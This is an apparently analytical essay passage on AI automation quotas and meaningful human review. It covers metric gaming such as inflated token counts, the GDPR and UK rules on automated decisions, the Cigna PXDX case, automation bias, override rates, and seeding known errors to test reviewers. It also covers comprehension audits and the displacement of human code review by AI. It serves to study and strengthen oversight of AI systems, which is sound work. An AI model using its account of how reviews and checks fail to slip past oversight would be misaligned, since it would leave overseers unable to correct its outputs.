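A fixed task list stops an office from splitting steps or adding documents after it has seen its score. But the office may help write the list. If the manager submits the eight-step version at the start, the office scores 75% on the first day, before automating anything new. Someone with no stake in the result should write the list, and every office should use the same one. The UAE's first phase falls somewhat short of this, since the projects and services now going forward came from the ministries themselves. A fixed list also doesn't stop a caseworker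 from doing a step and then passing the work through AI, which shifts credit for the step to the AI without changing the list.

Random audits can catch that, along with needless documents. Suppose 40 of an office's 1,000 files contain a document check that a person did and AI reworded. An auditor who examines 50 random files has about an 87% chance of opening at least one. Recognising the rewording is harder, because the file may contain only the final text. The auditor would need the earlier draft, and would then have to decide whether the AI system had improved the notes or merely changed the wording.

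Finding the waste also doesn't help unless somebody acts on it. Meta's staff could read the prompts behind each other's token counts, and according to Gergely, the waste at the top of the Claudeonomics leaderboard was obvious to anyone who looked. But the leaderboard stayed up until a news site wrote about it.

Shopify's checks work better in this respect, because a senior manager talks to the people who spend the most and the company cuts off an agent when someone's spending suddenly jumps. Gergely thinks those conversations would probably have exposed tokenmaxxing and embarrassed whoever was doing it. But checking only the heaviest users would miss engineers like those at Salesforce, who aimed to be just above average so that nobody would notice them. Talking to a few randomly chosen users each month would reach those people too.

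The last remedy is to keep the measurement out of decisions about pay and promotion, so that nobody gains by inflating it. Amazon's experience suggests that promising this isn't enough. Its employees had heard that token use wouldn't affect their reviews, but some inflated their totals anyway because they knew managers could see the numbers. A company could make the promise more believable by reporting only team totals and deleting individual records, although totals hide very little in a team of three. The company would also be unable to find an unusually good user of AI and ask how they worked, as Shopify did.

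The UAE does the opposite with its ministers, whose assessments depend on how fast they adopt agentic AI. Its incentives for lower-level staff look more promising. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs gives an award for the three best AI agents its staff build, judged on measurable impact rather than on how much anyone used AI. The award can still go to whoever presents their agent best, but staff can't win it by leaving an agent running overnight to raise their usage.

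## What makes human review meaningful

If the benefit office let its AI system check the supporting documents and recommend "award" or "refuse", the AI share, counted by steps, would rise to 80%, and the caseworker would do only the ten-minute review at the end. An applicant's protection against a mistake would depend on what the caseworker does in those ten minutes, which no AI share measures.

Human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. An office can supply all four, but using them is up to the reviewer, and this is the hardest condition to observe.

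Human review is meaningful if the reviewer would have changed a wrong recommendation. A caseworker who reads every file in full and approves every recommendation for a month could be an excellent reviewer. If the AI system made no mistakes that month, every approval was right, but if it made 50, the caseworker missed them all. The records look the same either way, and files in which the recommendation was right can't show whether the caseworker would have changed a wrong one.

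A caseworker who sees only the AI system's summary can't check it against the applicant's documents. If the payslips are forged and the system missed it, the caseworker might read only that the applicant earns $1,400 a month and that the payslips are in order. The caseworker could still notice contradictions within the summary, so this review has some value, but it can't catch the errors that matter most here.

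A caseworker who can object to an AI system's recommendation but not overturn it lacks authority. That may not matter if each objection goes to a manager who reads the file and can reverse the recommendation before the refusal letter goes out. The caseworker and the manager would then meet the definition of meaningful review together, though neither does alone. They would not meet it if the manager answered objections a month after the refusals.

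### The legal tests

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A decision with enough human involvement is not "solely" automated, so the restriction does not apply to it. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities said in joint guidelines that this involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review".

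The largest recent penalty came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million because its software had suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair as saying that a human should have reviewed these decisions first. The authority found that the decisions were fully automated, so it did not have to judge what level of human review would have been sufficient. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that there is no final court decision.

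The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case closer to the boundary between automated and human decisions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to meet their payment commitments, and banks use this score to decide on loans. The court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court observed that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and it saw a risk that companies could get round Article 22 if only the bank's final step counted as a decision.

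By the same reasoning, if caseworkers nearly always follow the benefit office's AI system when it recommends refusal, the system might be the one deciding. But the ruling concerned three separate parties, and the court was worried about a gap in protection between the agency and the bank. It is less clear how far the reasoning extends to an office that both runs the software and employs the reviewer. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous evidence, because careful reviewers would almost always agree with a very accurate system too.

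The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new law defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that such involvement requires a person to assess each decision before it takes effect. Designing the system beforehand doesn't count. Occasional spot checks don't count either, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. In the benefit office, a manager who rereads 50 of 1,000 files can learn a lot about the software but has not reviewed the other 950 decisions. In November 2026,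 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists what those people must be able to do, beginning with understanding what the system can and can't do. The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, also covers interpreting the output, overriding it and stopping the system.

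| Condition | UK draft guidance | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The reviewer considers the relevant data and factors | The reviewer can interpret the output correctly |
| Time | Review comes before the decision takes effect, with no minimum time per case | No minimum time per case |
| Competence | The reviewer has training in the system's logic, limits and risks | The reviewer can understand the system's limits and stay aware of over-reliance |
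| Authority | The reviewer may alter the decision | The reviewer can disregard, override or reverse the output |
| Actual use | The reviewer does this for every decision | The reviewer has the ability, whether or not they use it |

A caseworker who clicks "approve" without opening the file would fail the UK test, but the AI system they use could still satisfy Article 14, provided it had a working override button and gave them the means to understand its output.

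Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The EU postponed it in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance weren't ready. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions about jobs and eligibility for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The law firm Cooley gives a later date, 2 August 2030, for systems intended for public authorities. In the Act's original version, that was the deadline for public-sector systems already in use. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, changed the dates but not the wording of Article 14.

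On 10 June 2026, Italy's government gave preliminary approval to two decrees that would prevent employers from letting AI alone decide whom to hire, dismiss or discipline. The decrees still needed parliamentary review as of 25 June (*Italy approves draft AI decrees*, Erboli, 2026). A person with genuine authority would have to make such decisions "or at least" validate them. That wording covers authority well but the other conditions less well, since a manager with the power to stop a dismissal could still validate dismissals too quickly to review each one properly.

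### When review exists only on paper

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* found that many recruitment decisions by UK employers were solely automated in practice, although the employers had told the ICO that their software only supported hiring managers, who looked at the scores and chose the candidates. In its case study, the software labels candidates green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the software alone decided the red rejections.

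The same manager can therefore provide meaningful review for some candidates and none for others. Suppose there are 20 green candidates, 30 amber and 50 red, and the manager properly considers all the greens and half the ambers. The hiring log records all 100 decisions as made by a person, but only 35 candidates received meaningful review. None of the 50 red candidates did, although they had the most to gain from a second look.

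The best-known example of nominal review is PXDX, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna, which the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on in 2023. An algorithm checked each test or procedure against a list of those Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said that when it wasn't on the list, company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

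That comes to 100 hours of doctors' time for all 300,000 denials. One minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours.

On this account, the doctors had the medical training and presumably the authority to approve a claim, but lacked the patient's records and the time to read them. Their denials would still have complied with a rule that only required a qualified doctor to sign. A decision share calculated from the signatures would not have revealed the problem either, since doctors signed every denial.

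Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to describe it as a way to reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews came after treatment, so they could leave a patient with a bill but could not prevent care. In court, Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

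In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over PXDX proceed, including claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, relying on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care is necessary (Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits to the six named plaintiffs, but allowed them to try again (Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025). In August 2026, the two sides asked the court to make 29 October the deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients. The allegations about how the doctors reviewed claims have not yet gone to trial, which an earlier order set for 30 November 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)).

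Complaints alone would not have revealed how many of the denials were wrong. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, or about 15,000 of the 300,000. One patient who appealed, himself a doctor, had to go through a second Cigna doctor and then an outside reviewer before the company paid for his $350 blood test.

### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with enough time and the full file may accept a wrong answer because a machine produced it. This tendency to rely too much on automated output is called automation bias. It may partly explain why only one of 13 editors in Do and colleagues' audio description experiment corrected the wrong folding angle in the AI draft. But the editors were beginners, and some might have got the angle wrong without a draft.

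Human review seems to work better when reviewers feel responsible for their decisions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The effect may be weaker with language models because, unlike the automation of the 1990s, they can explain their mistakes fluently.

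Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. This is evidence about competence rather than automation bias. A caseworker who has calculated entitlements by hand for ten years may notice a strange figure that a new colleague who trained with the software would accept. The effect could be much smaller for people who already know their job well.

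Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias and requires that reviewers be able to stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. This seems right, because a provider can put a warning in the manual, but the benefit office decides whether the caseworker sees "refuse" at the top of the screen before opening the file. The office could hide the recommendation until the caseworker has recorded their own decision. That would probably reduce the bias more than a warning would, but the software would then save less time.

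### Why an override rate isn't enough

The override rate, the fraction of AI outputs that a human reviewer changes or rejects, is the most convenient measure of review because software can count it automatically. Suppose an AI system gives the wrong recommendation in 50 of 1,000 applications, and a reviewer overturns ten recommendations, nine of them correctly. The reviewer has caught only 18% of the errors, even though a 1% override rate and nine correct changes out of ten could suggest a careful reviewer and a good system. The office sends out 42 wrong decisions, 41 that the reviewer missed and one that the reviewer introduced.

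A higher rate isn't necessarily better. The table compares four reviewers who receive the same 1,000 recommendations.

| Reviewer | Overturned | Rightly overturned | Override rate | Errors caught | Wrong decisions sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50 |
| Catches a few errors | 10 | 9 | 1% | 18% | 42 |
| Catches most errors | 46 | 45 | 4.6% | 90% | 6 |
| Overturns files at random | 100 | 5 | 10% | 10% | 140 |

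The random reviewer has the highest override rate and does nearly three times as much damage as having no review. An agency that set a minimum override rate to prevent rubber-stamping would encourage this kind of review.

The average can also hide which errors get through. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors are wrongful refusals and 20 are wrongful awards. If a reviewer worries about fraud, the nine errors they catch might all be wrongful awards. They would have caught 45% of the mistakes that cost the agency money and none of the ones that deprived an applicant of income. The hiring manager in the ICO's case study similarly looked closely at the people the software favoured and hardly at all at the ones it rejected. An office should therefore report awards and refusals separately.

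However, the office can calculate these catch rates only if it knows which 50 recommendations were wrong, and it needs the reviewer because it doesn't know that in advance.

### Planting known errors

The office can avoid this problem by planting errors itself. Someone outside the team copies old files whose correct outcome is certain, changes the names, and alters the recommendation or a figure behind it. For example, a file might count a child twice or include a payslip that doesn't match the bank statement. The files go into the ordinary queue, and the office counts how many the reviewers correct, then removes them all from the system. Airports do much the same when they add images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags.

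If reviewers correct nine of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 18%, with a 95% range of roughly 10% to 31%. That range is wide, but it rules out the possibility that reviewers catch most mistakes. Each file takes 25 minutes of the caseworker's time, including the document check, so the test takes about 21 hours. It also shows whether a caseworker who approves everything would correct a file that contained an error.

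The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors there were, a method software testers call error seeding. If reviewers found nine real errors and their catch rate is 18%, there were probably about 9 ÷ 0.18 = 50. Using the range for the catch rate gives 29 to 92, and chance variation in the number of real errors found would widen that further.

Both estimates assume that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If the planted errors are too obvious, such as a child's birth date in 2071, every reviewer will catch them and score well. The planted errors should therefore be copies of real mistakes by the software that were found through appeals or careful rechecks, although the subtlest mistakes may never have been found. The office also needs to plant some correct files that look suspicious. Otherwise, reviewers who expect a test could raise their scores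 by overturning anything unusual.

Reviewers who know that the queue contains planted errors will probably pay more attention. A test that runs for only one week will therefore slightly overstate how well they usually review, but if the test runs all year, the extra attention is a benefit.

### Comprehension audits

Planting errors works well when cases are similar and have a known right answer. Research at an AI company often lacks both similar cases and known answers, and people there may approve work they no longer follow. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also point out that a task can count as "led" by AI on Epoch AI's scale if a person supervises and approves it, whether or not that person understands it.

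In a proposed comprehension audit, independent auditors test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. The unit of audit is a "contribution", such as an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to how a company trains a model. Its purpose and effect define it, so a team can't shrink it by splitting up the work. One contribution may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted the results are responsible for all of it, however much AI did.

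The auditors work inside the company for months and can do a limited number of audits. They choose some contributions because they are important or show signs of little human attention, and ideally choose others at random. If a fraction *f* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if 25% of contributions would fail, and 90 audits if 5% would.

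A single failure is a good reason to look more closely, but it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Even if the true failure rate were only 5%, seventeen audits would have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure.

In an audit, the auditors first study the code, results and records of past decisions without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, perhaps 90 minutes long and similar to a doctoral oral exam. The team may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. Team members must also say if they learned something only after the work was finished. No one person needs to know everything, as long as somebody in the room can answer each important question.

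How much they need to know depends on the subject:

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and why the team made its main choices |
| Familiarity | The key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The inner workings of the AI model, where nobody has to know more than the field does |

The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail, and one critical gap is enough for a fail. The company must then pause the release of anything that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the team has fixed the gap and the auditors have verified the fix. After repeated fails, the whole unit loses its permission to release, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. The team can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. A team that doesn't attend the meeting with the auditors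 faces the same restrictions until the meeting takes place. None of this should affect anyone's performance review, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't know.

One objection is that nobody fully understands modern AI models, so every team would fail. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the lowest level exists for this reason, and that the other two require only what researchers have traditionally known about their own work.

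Overhead is a harder problem. If each meeting involves four researchers and two auditors for 90 minutes, 17 meetings take 153 person-hours per quarter, which is little for a large AI company. Preparation is likely to take far more time, since the auditors must be experts and have to learn the company's private methods before they can ask good questions. A pause in releases could be a larger burden still. Bodkin and colleagues argue that sampling keeps the overhead modest and that the risk justifies it at the leading companies. They concede that the necessary expertise is scarce and that the method may be difficult to extend to AI research more broadly.

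Competition could also push companies to weaken the audits. Bodkin and colleagues answer that Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, though neither promise includes testing what staff understand. They think binding rules for all competing companies would be the strongest protection. Without such rules, a company that paused for a month after a failed audit would be relying on its rivals to do the same.

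Bodkin and colleagues reject review by a second AI system as a substitute for human review until somebody shows that it is adequate. That is a reasonable default, but nobody has shown that the audits they propose are adequate either. No company has tried them, and the grading rules are untested. A team could explain its design well in the audit interview and still miss a wrong number in the results. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot at a leading AI company, without binding pauses. It would be more informative if the auditors also planted errors in the teams' work and checked whether the teams that pass the interview are the ones that find them.

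## Whether a minimum AI share leaves room for human review

An automation quota could lead an office to cut human review even if its reviewers are capable. A person does the review as part of the task, so it may lower the measured AI share. An office that falls short of the quota must then take some work away from people, and review is among the easiest work to cut. Whether this happens depends on how review counts toward the quota and on what else the office could do to meet it.

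### The arithmetic of a 75% quota

Measured in human-equivalent time, the AI system does 35 of the 60 minutes of work in a benefit application, or 58%. A 75% quota would require it to do 45 minutes. The system already extracts the data, calculates the entitlement and writes the letter, so unless the office adds unnecessary material to the file, it can comply only by giving the system one of the caseworker's two steps.

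| What the office changes | AI share if review counts | AI share if review is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 of 60 minutes, 58% | 35 of 50 minutes, 70% |
| AI takes over the document check | 50 of 60, 83% | 50 of 50, 100% |
| AI takes over the review | 45 of 60, 75% | 35 of 50, 70% |

If review counts, automating either step is enough. But an office that keeps a ten-minute human review of every application can't raise its AI share above 83%, however good its software becomes. If AI does the other 50 minutes and a person reviews for *r* minutes, the AI share is 50 ÷ (50 + *r*). To meet a quota *q*, the review can therefore last at most 50 × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q* minutes. That is nearly 17 minutes at 75%, about five and a half at 90%, and less than three at 95%.

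Such a quota also penalises an office for reviewing more carefully. Once AI checks the documents, the caseworker has 15 spare minutes per application. The obvious use for that time is a longer review, because nobody has read the payslips yet. But a 25-minute review would lower the AI share to 50 of 75 minutes, or 67%, and the office would miss its quota.

If a quota leaves human review out of the total, cutting review doesn't raise the AI share. Google's 75% figure measures how much code AI generated, regardless of who approved it, so a manager told to reach 90% couldn't get there by cancelling reviews. Other quotas count only whole services that AI delivers by itself, which is one reading of the UAE's target. Under such a quota, an office would get no credit for an application that a person spent ten minutes reviewing.

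It is harder to say how much effort cutting review would take. Software that recognises forged payslips might take a year to buy and test, whereas the office could probably automate the review by changing a setting so that every recommendation takes effect unless somebody objects. Padding is even easier. If the AI system writes three needless 15-minute documents for each file, its share rises to 80 of 105 minutes, or 76%, and the office can keep the review. An auditor who stopped the padding would therefore remove the one easy way to comply that leaves the review intact.

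The office also has to consider what happens after a wrong decision. The Dutch fine against Uber suggests that removing human review can be very expensive. But much of the harm falls on applicants, who may never appeal, and it isn't counted in the office's budget. Cutting review therefore saves money mainly for organisations that don't have to pay for their mistakes.

### When output outgrows the reviewers

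Leaving review out of the quota doesn't give anyone more time to do it. Suppose a caseworker has 450 working minutes a day. At 25 minutes per application, they can handle 18. If AI takes over the document check, they can review 45 applications for ten minutes each or 150 for three minutes each. The AI share is 83% in both cases if the office keeps the review's weight at ten minutes, so the agency couldn't tell from the share how long each review took.

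The closest real test of how a target affects review comes from a mid-sized software company, studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

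The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total, but a smaller share of them. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number with a human review rose from roughly 89 to 211, and the number with a human comment rose from 39 to 65. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

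The company's quality measures didn't get noticeably worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. After merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within two weeks than to open a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss incidents and hard-to-maintain code. A benefit office would have even less warning, because users tend to notice broken software, but a wrongly refused applicant may assume the decision was correct.

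The study only partly supports the argument about quotas. The company had no minimum AI share, so review never counted against its target, though skipping a slow review could still help an engineer merge more. Output also barely changed when the mandate began. It rose as individual developers started using AI and then used it more, so a company with the same tools and no target might have had much the same review problem. The study is better evidence that increased output displaces review than that mandates do.

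Chen and Stratton found a different response to the same pressure. At the 718 firms they studied, coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of completed work items, which firms close once the code is in use, did not increase significantly, and the estimates ruled out a rise of more than 12%. The items did not get bigger either, judging by a model that predicted how long each would take an engineer. The estimates rely on differences in when firms adopted AI coding tools, which came partly from how long security checks, legal approval and trials took.

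Code review held back the extra code. Quartz (2026) reports an even larger gap in a study of more than 100,000 developers: the latest tools produced 741% more lines of code but only 20% more software releases.

An organisation whose reviewers can't keep up has to accept slower output, hire more reviewers or review less. On average, the firms Chen and Stratton studied seem to have accepted slower output, while the company with the doubling target mostly moved review to AI. Two studies aren't enough to show that the target caused this difference, but a manager whose bonus depends on a quota has a reason to prefer less review to a longer queue.

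Open-source projects have the same problem, even though they have no common employer or target. Bodkin and colleagues studied pull requests at 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared those from early 2024, when they could detect none written by AI, with those merged up to June 2026. Human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell to 36% of the earlier rate in pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% in those without. Some of the pull requests without traces were probably AI-written too, since developers can remove the traces.

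Despite the decline, reviewers may have written slightly more comments on each contributor's work than in 2024. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as before, and multiplying that by 46% gives 1.3. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with a pooled rate, but it fits what happened at the company with the doubling target. The median reviewer there kept writing comments in about three reviews a month while their approvals without comment doubled. In both cases, reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of close attention to give as the amount of code grew.

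Bodkin and colleagues also found that the share of pull requests with any human review stayed high for most contributors, at about 80% where they detected no AI use. The exception was 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, apparently with automated tools. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but less than 30% later, partly because the mix of active projects changed.

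Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, mostly in the first seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

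Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation. But the agents were also improving, so reviewers may have had fewer faults to comment on. Planting known errors in some of the pull requests would have distinguished the two explanations. If habituation is real, an office can't protect the quality of its reviews just by guaranteeing ten minutes for each one.

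### The case for reviewing fewer files

A defender of quotas can reply that reading every file isn't the best use of a caseworker's time. Suppose 150 applications arrive each day and the AI system gets 5% of them wrong. The caseworker could spend three minutes on each application, or pick 45 at random and spend ten minutes on each. If a ten-minute review catches 90% of the errors in the files reviewed, reviewing the sample catches 27% of all errors. Reading every file for three minutes is better only if it catches more than 27%, and the inattentive reviewer in the earlier example, who approved almost everything, caught 18%.

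Choosing files by risk catches more errors than choosing at random. If software can pick out the 45 riskiest applications, and these contain 60% of the errors, reviewing them properly catches 54% of all errors. But the software may give the lowest risk scores to files with the kinds of mistakes it is worst at detecting. The office should therefore include a few random files in the review, perhaps five a day, to find errors the risk score misses.

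This also weakens the arithmetical case against quotas, because a quota normally applies to an office's whole workload. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 applications are set to be refused. The caseworker spends the full 25 minutes on each of these, and AI handles the other 700 alone. AI then does 52,500 of 60,000 minutes, or 87.5%, even with review time counted. That is more than the 83% an office can reach if it gives every application a ten-minute review, and a person still reads the documents before any applicant loses their income.

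AI reviewers could provide a first filter. Anthropic, which calls human code review "a new bottleneck", now has Claude read every proposed code change before it can merge. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website.

Those bugs had got past whatever checks Anthropic used at the time, so this is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer. It is much weaker evidence for removing the human one, because the test didn't include the bugs that people had caught. Anthropic also says its engineers made these mistakes. Claude may be worse at finding its own, if the misunderstanding that caused a bug also makes the code look right when Claude rereads it.

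In the benefit office, replacing human review with an AI filter lets through far more errors than adding the filter to human review. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the filter catches a third of these errors, and a careful person catches 90% of the errors that reach them. Then 5 wrong decisions get through with the person alone, about 33 with the filter alone, and about 3 with both.

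An office could also begin by reviewing every application, then review fewer as evidence of accuracy accumulates. If 100 applications in a row are correct, the error rate is probably below 3%, using the usual 95% standard. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 correct applications in a row. Both figures hold only if the reviewers would have noticed an error. The count should start again whenever the supplier changes the software.

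The most attractive argument for quotas is that automation gives people time for better review. AI's document check would free 250 hours for every 1,000 applications, but somebody has to decide to spend those hours on review. The company with the doubling target used most of its gains to produce more code, and a benefit agency that has to cut its budget might use them to employ fewer caseworkers.

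Concentrating review on the risky files is probably better than glancing at every file. A moderate quota for the AI's share leaves time for this, but a quota of 95% would leave very little. The approach is also legally weaker, because under the UK regulator's draft guidance, a decision that nobody looked at is solely automated even if the office checked a sample of similar ones.

### China's adoption target

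China's government has combined a high AI adoption target with a principle that people keep the final decision. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) calls for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

The principle comes from a later policy on AI agents. Three government bodies issued the policy on 8 May 2026, and it covers 19 areas of use, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026) describes the policy as a concrete measure for carrying out the State Council's plan.

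The policy translated unofficially into English in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* distinguishes three kinds of decision: those reserved for the user, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make by itself. Users must keep the right to know what an agent does on its own and "the ultimate decision-making authority" over those actions. The policy calls for clear boundaries between the three kinds but doesn't specify which decisions fall into each. In sensitive sectors, regulators will determine where agents may be used and apply measures such as testing and product recalls.

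The target doesn't conflict with the principle, because it measures how widely people use devices and agents, not how much of the work those tools do. A caseworker who uses an agent on every file and spends an hour reviewing each one would add as much to the penetration rate as one who never reviews anything, so the target gives nobody a reason to cut review.

However, the principle protects the user, who in a benefit office would normally be the caseworker or the agency. An applicant gains from the caseworker's final authority only if the caseworker has time to use it. The policy sets no minimum review time, and a caseworker with 150 files to approve in a day would still have the final say over all of them.

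### Rules that protect review

A quota can reward an office for removing human review, and it can help raise the volume of work until nobody has time to review properly. Four rule changes would each help with at least one of these problems.

| Rule | Reward for cutting review | Time for each review |
|---|---|---|
| Leave review out of the total | Gone | Unprotected |
| Set a minimum for review quality | Remains, but the minimum limits the damage | Protected, if the test measures errors caught |
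| Exempt consequential decisions | Gone for those decisions | Protected only if the office moves staff to them |
| Suspend the quota when reviewers catch fewer errors | Remains until a test fails | Easier to restore after a failure |

The simplest change is to leave review out of the total, but then someone has to define review. If the manager renames the document check "document review", both of the caseworker's steps drop out and the AI share becomes 35 of 35 minutes, or 100%. That would make the quota meaningless, but a person would still check the applicant's payslips. This is much better than the office meeting the quota honestly by dropping the review.

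For the second rule, He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output. Coverage is easy to count, but depth is harder to measure. Their own measure of depth, whether the reviewer wrote a comment, would not work as a target because a reviewer could type "looks good" on everything. A minimum review time could be gamed too, since a caseworker can leave a file open while doing something else. The office would do better to require reviewers to catch, say, 80% of planted errors, provided that somebody outside the office chooses the errors.

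If consequential decisions such as refusals were exempt from the quota, a caseworker in the benefit office could spend 25 minutes or two hours on a refusal without lowering the office's score. Deciding which awards to exempt is harder. If the AI system awards $400 a month to somebody entitled to $900, the office records an award, but the applicant may be nearly as badly off as someone who was refused. The exemption would therefore have to include unusually low awards, and somebody other than the manager would have to set the threshold.

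The fourth rule suspends the quota when reviewers start missing errors, much as Bodkin and colleagues' audits would pause a release when a team can't explain its work. The trigger should be a drop in the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, not in the number of real errors they correct, because that number also falls when the software improves.

Chance will sometimes trigger a suspension. Suppose the agency plants 50 errors each quarter and suspends the quota if reviewers catch fewer than 40. An office whose true catch rate has slipped to 60% will almost certainly fail. But an office with a true rate of 85% still has a 12% chance of failing each quarter, and about a 40% chance of failing at least once in a year.

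The agency could reduce these false alarms to between 1% and 2% by waiting for two failures in a row. But during the extra quarter, an office that makes 50 errors a month and catches 60% of them would send out about 60 wrong decisions, compared with about 22 if it caught 85%. A needless suspension only lets the office miss an automation target for three months, so one failed test should probably be enough.
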